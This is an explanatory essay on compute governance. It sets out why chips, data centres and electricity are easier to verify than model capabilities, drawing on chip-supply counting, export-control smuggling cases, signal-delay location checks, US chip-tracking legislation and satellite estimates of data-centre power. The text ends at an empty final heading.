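# Compute as a governance lever: why chips, data centres and electricity are easier to verify than model capabilities

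## The argument and the terms it uses

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the computing power it uses. "Compute" covers both the chips that developers use to build and run AI systems and the calculations those chips perform. Governments already subsidise chip factories and restrict exports of the most advanced chips, and some impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set size. Many of these policies, and most of the more ambitious proposals for international agreements, rest on the claim that outsiders can more reliably check how much compute a developer has and uses than what its models can do.

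*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who took nothing on the company's word could count the machines in a building, check the electricity meter against the utility's bills, and ask the chip supplier what it delivered. But if the company told her that its newest model could not help an amateur break into a bank's network, she would have to test the model. If the model failed at the task, she still would not know whether it lacked the skill or she had asked in the wrong way.

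### Chips, training runs and units

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple arithmetic operations at the same time. The best known are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and people in the industry use "GPU" loosely for other AI chips too. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often express a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would have the same computing power.

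A cluster is a set of chips that works as one system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the word even for chips in different places, though developers usually keep a cluster together because communication over distance reduces efficiency. A data centre is the building that houses the cluster, along with its power supply and cooling. One building can hold several clusters, and most data centres also run software unrelated to AI.

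In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents. In post-training, the developer shapes the model for actual tasks, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. Post-training typically needed much less compute than pretraining when Sastry and colleagues wrote, but developers have since put far more compute into it. A single answer takes little compute, but the answers add up. In an older estimate that Sastry and colleagues cite, Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90 per cent of its workload. A data centre full of busy AI chips may therefore be doing no training.

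The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The abbreviations look similar, but the quantities are as different as distance and speed. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and his successor revoked, used both. It required reports on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

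Logs and bills use a third unit, the GPU-hour, which is one chip in use for one hour. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires separate information about the chip's speed and how much of its capacity was used.

### From operations to chips, time and power

The following calculation connects the units for a training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips. It assumes that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, well below its rated peak, because chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

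- 10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million GPU-hours
- 69 million GPU-hours ÷ 2,160 hours (90 days) ≈ 32,000 chips
- 32,000 chips × 1 kilowatt ≈ 32 megawatts

A developer that takes longer than 90 days can do the same work with fewer chips, and the electrical load falls in proportion.

| Length of run | H100 chips | Power at 1 kW per chip | Power at 1.3 kW per chip |
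|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | about 96,000 | 96 MW | about 125 MW |
| 90 days | about 32,000 | 32 MW | about 42 MW |
| 1 year | about 7,900 | 8 MW | about 10 MW |

The last column is included because 1 kilowatt is a round number and probably too low. Sastry and colleagues give 10.2 kilowatts for a standard Nvidia system with eight H100s, or about 1.3 kilowatts a chip, excluding the cluster's networking, storage and cooling. The calculation also assumes that every chip runs continuously for the whole period, and it leaves out failed runs and preliminary experiments. If the useful speed per chip were half the assumed figure, the other figures would double.

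An inspector can do the same calculation in reverse. If she finds 32,000 H100s and knows they have been in place for 90 days, she can conclude that the site performed at most about 10^26 useful FLOP at the assumed speed. It may have performed far fewer, since the chips could have been idle for a month or used to serve customers.

### What sets compute apart from data and algorithms

Developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the most governable of these because it has four properties.

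Compute is *detectable*. A large training cluster has tens of thousands of chips, draws as much power as tens of thousands of American households, and sits in an industrial building that can cost billions of dollars. Compute is also *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, most simply by disconnecting it, and a chip busy with one user's work cannot do another's at the same time. It is *quantifiable*, because anyone with access can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Finally, it has a *concentrated supply chain*. One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds.

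Data and algorithms behave differently because people can copy them. Once someone has published a training method, the whole world can have it at almost no cost, and deleting the original changes nothing. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. A trained model is also a file, which a thief or a careless employee can duplicate. They summarise the comparison in a set of ratings:

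| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These scores are the judgement of the paper's 19 authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI when it appeared. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors, raises this point and calls suspicion of industry bias healthy. The gap between compute and the other inputs is widest in detectability, where data, algorithms and trained models all score low. The gap in excludability is narrower than the ease of copying suggests, presumably because a company can keep its data and models secret as long as its security holds.

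Popular versions of the argument claim slightly more than the long paper does. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) wrote that the chips for advanced training "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously". In the long paper, Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might put a data centre underground or inside another kind of industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal which models are inside it. They also distinguish between two things that "quantifiable" can refer to. The computing power of a set of chips is easy to state, but in 2024 the methods for measuring how much compute went into a particular model were not yet fully standardised.

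### Correct and complete

Verification means checking a party's claim against evidence that does not depend on that party's word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows the roles of Prover and Verifier from computer security. The Prover, a company or government, wants to show that it has kept the rules, and the Verifier checks whether it has. The Prover first declares what large clusters it owns and what it has used them for. The Verifier then has to establish that the declaration is correct (what it contains is true) and complete (it leaves nothing out).

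The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear safeguards, the system the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states keep nuclear material out of weapons. The IAEA (2013) says it has the right and the obligation to verify both. Verifying correctness gives assurance that a state has not diverted material from its declared activities, and verifying completeness gives assurance that it has no undeclared activities. Before 1991, inspectors concentrated on declared material and missed Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme. Work to close this gap began in 1993 and led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a template for supplementary agreements that give inspectors more information and access to more places.

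Even with those powers, completeness is the harder half to verify. For 2024, the IAEA reported on 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. It concluded for 75 of them that *all* nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, it could conclude this only for *declared* material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material or activity. It was not accusing those states of hiding anything, but its evaluations were unfinished despite six decades of inspection experience and more than 3,000 verification activities in the field that year. According to an article in the IAEA's Bulletin, inspectors cannot deal with completeness effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state.

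Part of the difficulty is logical. An inspector can refute a declaration by finding one hidden cluster, but she cannot fully prove it by searching buildings and finding nothing. An empty search only makes a hidden cluster less likely, and how much less depends on how good the search is. Suppose she begins with a 10 per cent suspicion that a developer has a hidden cluster, and her search would find such a cluster four times out of five. If she finds nothing, her suspicion should fall to (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2 per cent. If the search would succeed only one time in five, it should fall only to about 8 per cent. The IAEA's full conclusion is limited in the same way, because it rests on finding *no indications* of undeclared material, and the IAEA (2022) accepts in its safeguards glossary that absolute assurance is not possible.

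For AI, Baker and colleagues break the Verifier's task into four questions:

- Did the declared training and inference happen as declared?
- Do the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require?
- Did known clusters do any large-scale work that nobody declared?
- Do any large clusters exist that nobody declared?

A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If a Verifier would catch a false report nine times out of ten but a hidden cluster only three times out of ten, a sensible cheat builds a hidden cluster, and the whole arrangement has roughly a 30 per cent chance of catching him. Baker and colleagues note the complication that someone could spread a violation thinly over several checks. Their second question differs from the others because the Verifier may have to find out what a model can do, and counting chips does not help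 with that.

Baker and colleagues argue for accounting for compute rather than the other things every developer needs, because electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up too little space. A Verifier who tried to account for all of a country's electricity, or for every storage drive, would have to intrude much further into ordinary life. Unlike algorithms, chips also come from factories where they can be counted, which gives a Verifier a starting point for a complete count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes locating chips at one moment, by self-report and inspection or by monitoring the factories, and keeping them under watch from then on. If the total is trustworthy, a Verifier can detect missing chips by subtracting the number accounted for.

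### The argument in premises

Sastry and colleagues present compute as one of several tools of AI governance. Their argument is set out below with numbered steps, which the original lacks, and a stronger conclusion.

**Premise 1.** Compute leaves physical traces. Large-scale AI work needs chips, buildings and electricity in amounts that outsiders can detect.

**Premise 2.** Several parties record the use of compute in agreed units, so that an inspector can compare one party's figures with another's.

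**Premise 3.** Nobody can establish a model's capabilities as firmly as its compute.

**Premise 4.** Compute tracks what the rules are for.

**Conclusion.** Rules on AI should attach to compute.

Premise 1 matters mainly for completeness, because physical traces might reveal an undeclared cluster. Premise 2 matters mainly for correctness, because if the developer's logs, the cloud company's invoices and the utility's meter readings disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

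Premise 3 is a comparison, so it can be true even if tests of models are informative. A capability is what a model can do when it has suitable prompts, tools and running time. Elicitation is the testers' term for trying to bring out a model's best performance. A poor result may reflect weak elicitation, so, like the inspector's empty search, it does not prove that the capability is absent.

Premise 4 connects the other three to policy. Those three establish only that compute is easier to check than capability, which is not by itself a reason to regulate it. Legislators who set a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a duty or limit applies, usually want to reach models that could do serious harm, and they treat a large training run as a sign of such a model. Scaling laws support this link by showing that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not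 seen, falls in a regular way as compute rises. Growing algorithmic efficiency weakens this link, because developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute.

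## Counting chips from factory to owner

To find missing chips, a verifier can subtract the chips it has accounted for from the total produced, so it needs a reliable total. The best source is the factory, because very few companies can make AI chips and each keeps records for its own purposes. Keeping the count accurate each time a chip changes owners is much harder.

### From the lithography machine to the buyer

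AI chips are made on silicon wafers, using lithography machines that print circuit patterns with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines. It also installs and services them, so it knows which factories have them. TSMC, in Taiwan, turns the wafers into processors and records how many wafers it starts and how many working processors it gets from them. These figures affect what it charges, so TSMC loses money if it undercounts, and customers have reason to complain if it overcounts.

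The next step, advanced packaging, joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it busy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC dominates this step too, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. The memory makers' sales provide a second count of chips. An H100 carries five stacks, so 100,000 H100s need 500,000 stacks, plus some for faulty units. If the memory makers had delivered 700,000 stacks for those H100s, the excess would need an explanation.

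The finished chips belong to the company that designed them, most often Nvidia. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter to investors, who can sue if the figures are false. It sells many of the chips to server makers such as Super Micro and Dell, which build them into machines with serial numbers and sell those to cloud companies, distributors and other buyers. These sales produce invoices, shipping papers, customs declarations and warranty registrations.

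Up to the server maker, buyers and sellers usually have different interests, which keeps their records accurate. Further down the chain, a reseller and a buyer may both profit from a false invoice, so neither has a reason to correct it.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that an international body could track every new AI chip from fabrication to its installation in a monitored building. The body would need to watch only a handful of plants, and in the worst case governments could halt production. They also argue that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such a plant is too large and complex. However, they consider only technical feasibility, not commercial interests or sovereignty, which are likely to be the main obstacles.

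### How far public information gets

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes estimates of chip ownership that are the nearest public substitute for a register. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them.

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips from aggregate figures such as revenue, without following individual chips. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in $102.3 billion from AI computing hardware. Epoch splits such revenue among chip models and uses their prices to estimate how many Nvidia sold. It then divides the total among buyers. Nvidia has told investors that its few largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each one's share (for Microsoft, about 21 per cent in 2024). Epoch compares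 these shares with what the companies report spending on buildings and equipment. Meta's spending grew so fast in 2025 that its old share of 11 per cent no longer looked plausible, so Epoch raised it to about 13 per cent. Epoch assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to those two companies.

The evidence is better for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. CoreWeave disclosed that it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024. That is 1,472 watts per chip, close to Epoch's separate estimate of 1,454 watts for H100 servers. For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, from which Epoch inferred the number of chips. To check the result, Epoch calculated that this many chips should earn $4.93 billion in rent; CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. A Verifier would have better records and would likewise derive one party's figure from another's to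 see whether they agree.

Koopmanschap and Barten write of "chips", but their numbers are almost certainly H100-equivalents, so an inspector should not expect to find 15.7 million physical devices. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. That is 14.3 million of the 20.2 million total. Adding about 550,000 H100-equivalents for xAI and about 800,000 for CoreWeave gives almost exactly 15.7 million. The traced part of the world's AI compute therefore seems to belong to just seven companies, which makes a Verifier's work easier.

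The other 4.5 million fall into two groups. Epoch attributes 1.12 million to Chinese buyers without naming them. Nvidia chips bought through official channels account for about 400,000 of these, and Huawei chips for most of the rest. The remaining 3.36 million belong to "other" owners: dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects sponsored by governments outside the United States, research laboratories, and firms that buy their own machines, such as Tesla with about 120,000. Many of these owners are well known, but Epoch lacks the data to divide the chips among them. Still, one per cent of this group's compute would be about 34,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

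Even careful public estimates of chip ownership can be wrong by a large amount. Epoch's published ownership data stop at the end of 2025, and in April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake in its handling of Oracle's chips. The mistake had inflated the "other" category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, which is about 5 per cent of the world total and equivalent to thirty large training clusters.

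The data also omit information a regulator would want. Epoch AI does not record which country a chip is in, and it counts rented chips as the property of the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear, although they are among the heaviest users. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) presents a separate set of estimates for five leading developers, which Epoch began in September 2026 to fill this gap. Timing causes smaller errors, because Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and weeks or months may pass before anyone switches the chip on.

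A government could do better than this, since it can demand invoices and serial numbers. The United States has had a strong reason to do so since October 2022, when it first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

### What smuggling reveals about the chain

Export controls are the longest practical test of whether a government can track chips after they leave the factory, and many chips have been smuggled despite them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

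Epoch made its estimate in two ways. The first added up the diversion cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted that total for allegations that may be false and scaled it up for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimated resale by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave a median of about 700,000.

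The estimate's weak point is the share of smuggling that is detected. Before any discount for false allegations, the 282,000 would imply a total of about 350,000 if investigators had found 80 per cent of the smuggling, or 2.8 million if they had found 10 per cent. Epoch's central guess of 25 per cent draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody knows the rate for chip smuggling.

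The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also published an estimate for 2024, which the newsletter ChinaTalk extended into 2025.

| H100-equivalents smuggled (90 per cent range) | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

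The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. The CNAS (2025) estimate is also very uncertain, with smuggled chips making up anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent of the training compute China acquired in 2024.

Two cases account for most of the documented volume. One concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch uses, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. These figures don't show whether the missing chips are in China or in a warehouse, and Epoch's model allows that none of them reached China. Nvidia later stopped supplying Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen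 Huang, has said that Megaspeed would not open some boxes.

The other case involves servers from Super Micro. US prosecutors allege that employees sold $2.5 billion worth to a front company that passed most of them on to China, and that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department extended the case. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, reports that the new indictment accuses a Chinese businessman, together with a cofounder of Super Micro and a third man, of financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranging their shipment to China. The charges have not yet been proved in court. Epoch had treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, so if both involve some of the same servers, its case total is too high. A much smaller case, involving a company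 named Hao Global, is better established. It led to a plea deal, and 1,776 chips apparently did reach China.

AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the smugglers showed US inspectors replica servers after the real ones had left for China. An earlier investigation by The Information, a technology news site, found smugglers copying the serial numbers of servers already in China and sticking them on other machines before an announced inspection, according to Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025. Inspectors who only count boxes and read labels will miss such substitutions. They would have to switch the servers on and check that the chips inside are genuine.

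Nearly all the known diversion happened after the chips had left Nvidia. Huang told senators in December 2026 that he believed smuggling was going on, and said under oath that the chips probably leaked from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He has an interest in saying so, but the cases fit his description, since most of the smuggled chips appear to have passed through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies. Inside China, where reselling the chips is legal, the trade spreads out further. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found close to 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips.

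It may still be possible to track chips after sale. Export controls restrict where sellers may send chips, but until now they have not required anyone to account for each chip afterwards. Megaspeed's shortfall came to light because someone compared imports with equipment on site. The smuggling shows that a concentrated factory stage cannot make up for poor records later on. A leak of 3 per cent may be tolerable if the aim is to slow a rival down, but not if the aim is to rule out secret training clusters, because 660,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for about twenty clusters that could each perform 10^26 operations in 90 days.

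### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A cheaper alternative to sending inspectors is to have each chip answer a message and measure how long the answer takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a trusted server, or "landmark", sends a random number to a chip in a data centre. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back, and the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres:

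maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

The real distance is usually shorter, because cables take detours and equipment adds delay. An owner can add delay to make the chip seem further away, but he cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Radio and laser links through the air are about 50% faster than fibre, so a Verifier who suspects such a link should allow for 1,500 kilometres. With several landmarks, she can narrow the location to the area where their circles overlap.

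The usefulness of the answer depends on geography. A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore rules out China, since Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, but it cannot distinguish Singapore from Malaysia. The same reply to a landmark in Taipei is nearly useless for export controls, because Shanghai and Shenzhen are both close enough to send one. Ruling out the mainland from Taipei would require a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds, which leaves very little time for the equipment in between. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited in TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, expects country-level accuracy.

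Strictly, the test locates the secret key rather than the chip itself. A smuggler who forwards the landmark's message from Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen will fail the test because the detour takes too long. But if he extracts the key from the chip, he can put it in a small device in Singapore that answers on time while the chip works in Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies this as the main security problem, and solving it requires chips that resist tampering. A reply also doesn't reveal who is using the chip or what it is computing, which would need other security features. A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, or it may be broken or offline.

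The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues against mandatory checks. It warns that location methods are brittle and untested at scale, and that some are easy to fool, such as those in which the device reports its own position. The concern about scale is fair, but the last objection does not apply to a signal-delay test, in which the landmark does the measuring.

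### Chip tracking in US law

Congress is now close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The text of the annual defence bill came out on 8 December 2026. It contains new duties for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). It would also impose an 18-month ban on exports to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's. The House could vote within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), so measures included in it have a good chance of becoming law.

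The tracking duties grew out of the Chip Security Act. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. Companies could comply through signal-delay checks or periodic audits at the buyer's site, and the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also lists certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips. The department decides which methods count. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, and that a smuggler with notice can prepare the site before the auditors arrive. The replica servers make this objection hard to dismiss.

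Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who cosponsored the act, told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's chips. He also wanted to prevent chips from starting without a valid export licence.

Nvidia's position has been less clear. Its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November Foster said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the act, adds that Nvidia has described software location checks as "technically feasible to develop", that prototypes run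 on H100s, and that the chips already transmit temperature and power data. The method therefore probably works on Nvidia's hardware, but how well it would hold up against a smuggler with a good laboratory is unknown.

### Chips that a factory count would miss

Even a perfect register that started tomorrow would leave out the chips that companies have already sold. About 20 million H100-equivalents existed at the end of 2025. Their share of the total is shrinking quickly, since Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, but the old chips will keep working for years. Someone would have to find them through declarations, old sales records and searches for the buildings that hold them. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that this needs to be done only once, when an agreement begins, provided that no new chips go unregistered afterwards.

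The count also excludes consumer graphics cards, which perform the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips and which shops sell to anyone. Their limited memory and slow connections make them a poor choice for a large training run. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude them from their analysis and leave open whether enough of them together could be used to break an agreement.

Companies can also rent access to chips instead of buying them. Chinese companies may lawfully use advanced chips in many foreign data centres, where ownership records and a location check would be accurate but would not show who was using the chips. The new defence bill would have the Commerce Department require licences for such remote access. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that cloud companies should have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, because Washington otherwise cannot know how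 China is using the chips.

China also has its own supply chain. Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, makes them in factories whose records no foreign inspector can access. TSMC has made some too, and was under investigation for it by June 2025, which suggests that even the most concentrated part of the global chain can supply the wrong customer. The Chinese chain is still small. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts Huawei's reported output for 2024 at 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, compared with roughly a million Nvidia chips that reached China legally. But tighter export controls give Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei, and a count at TSMC would miss the chips that SMIC makes for it.

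## Finding data centres by their buildings, heat and electricity

If a factory count misses some chips, a Verifier can look for the building that houses them. A running chip turns almost all its electricity into heat, and gives off about as much as a small electric heater. A site with 100,000 chips produces roughly 100 megawatts of heat, so it needs heavy cables and transformers to bring the power in and rows of cooling machines to get the heat out.

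### What a large site looks like from above

Operators pack AI chips closely together so that the chips can exchange data quickly. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips, stands a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so operators pump liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the hall. Some operators then use air-cooled chillers, which work like large refrigerators and release the heat outdoors. Others use cooling towers, which release it by evaporating some of the water. Both chillers and towers need open air, and the amount of equipment grows with the number of chips.

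Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its catalogue of AI data centres lists three features that together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories. Cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, sit on the roof or around the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row beside the building. A nearby substation receives power from the grid.

Epoch's analysts usually learn a data centre's approximate location from news reports, company announcements and other databases, then look for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked there for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings from their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. Permits provide details that the images don't show. In the United States, a site with diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit, which gives the number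 and size of the generators, and the application may include blueprints and the owner's name.

### From cooling fans to computing power

To estimate how much power a site can use, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures their fans. It has compared the size and capacity of hundreds of commercial cooling products, so it can estimate how much heat each unit removes. Two formulas then give the site's power:

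- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. It estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power that one chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

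At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the same building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a data centre's real capacity could be half or double the estimate from Epoch's model. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of it, and Epoch thinks four in five estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the real capacity. However, Epoch tuned the model on some of the same reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger.

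The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and its model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design is harder to assess because it has no obvious fans outside. Epoch's model does not cover it, although a building of this design can house tens of thousands of chips.

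Combining several kinds of evidence gives a better estimate of a data centre's power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates based on reported power figures, cooling equipment and chip numbers. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

By December 2026 Epoch AI had catalogued 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. It estimates that they hold 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The catalogue opened in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, and covered about 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A site can be missing without being secret, because Epoch concentrates on large sites, mostly American ones that opened in 2024 or later, and many data centres below 100 megawatts attract little attention. A government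 with its own satellites and access to permits should be able to find more.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Satellites can also photograph sites in countries that would not admit inspectors. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia and compare it with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

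The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The roofs in the North zone carry only a few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that those buildings probably do not house powerful AI chips. That left four buildings with dense cooling equipment, two in each of the other zones. The cooling model put their combined IT capacity at 286 megawatts.

A finished building may still be empty, so Epoch AI's analysts looked for signs of activity. One satellite image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades move in the moment between the satellite's recordings of different colours. Epoch's report, *Huawei Horinger*, also notes cars parked in front of one building. On this evidence, three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. To allow for empty racks, Epoch applied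 a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for the area and estimated that 170 megawatts of IT power were in use.

Nothing in the images identifies the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000, so if an agreement limited each site to 100,000 H100-equivalents, this estimate could not show whether Horinger complied. Because the estimate depends on sales figures, a Verifier could not use it as a fully independent check on those figures.

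Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger had about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power. The gap has since widened. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in early November, and the catalogue now lists it at 1,246.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 1,246 MW | 14% |
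| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,475,000 | 5.5% |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 | 40% |

Colossus 2 would seem about seven times as large as Horinger if judged by heat alone, but it has about 18 times the computing power, because Horinger's Huawei chips do less computation per unit of electricity. A verifier who assumed that both sites used the same chips would badly misjudge the computing power of at least one of them.

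Horinger may not be China's largest AI site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents at another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly for ByteDance. National totals are much less certain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity for AI and other uses differed by a factor of 15. Their own count, based on more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 gigawatts.

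### Checking a known site and finding an unknown one

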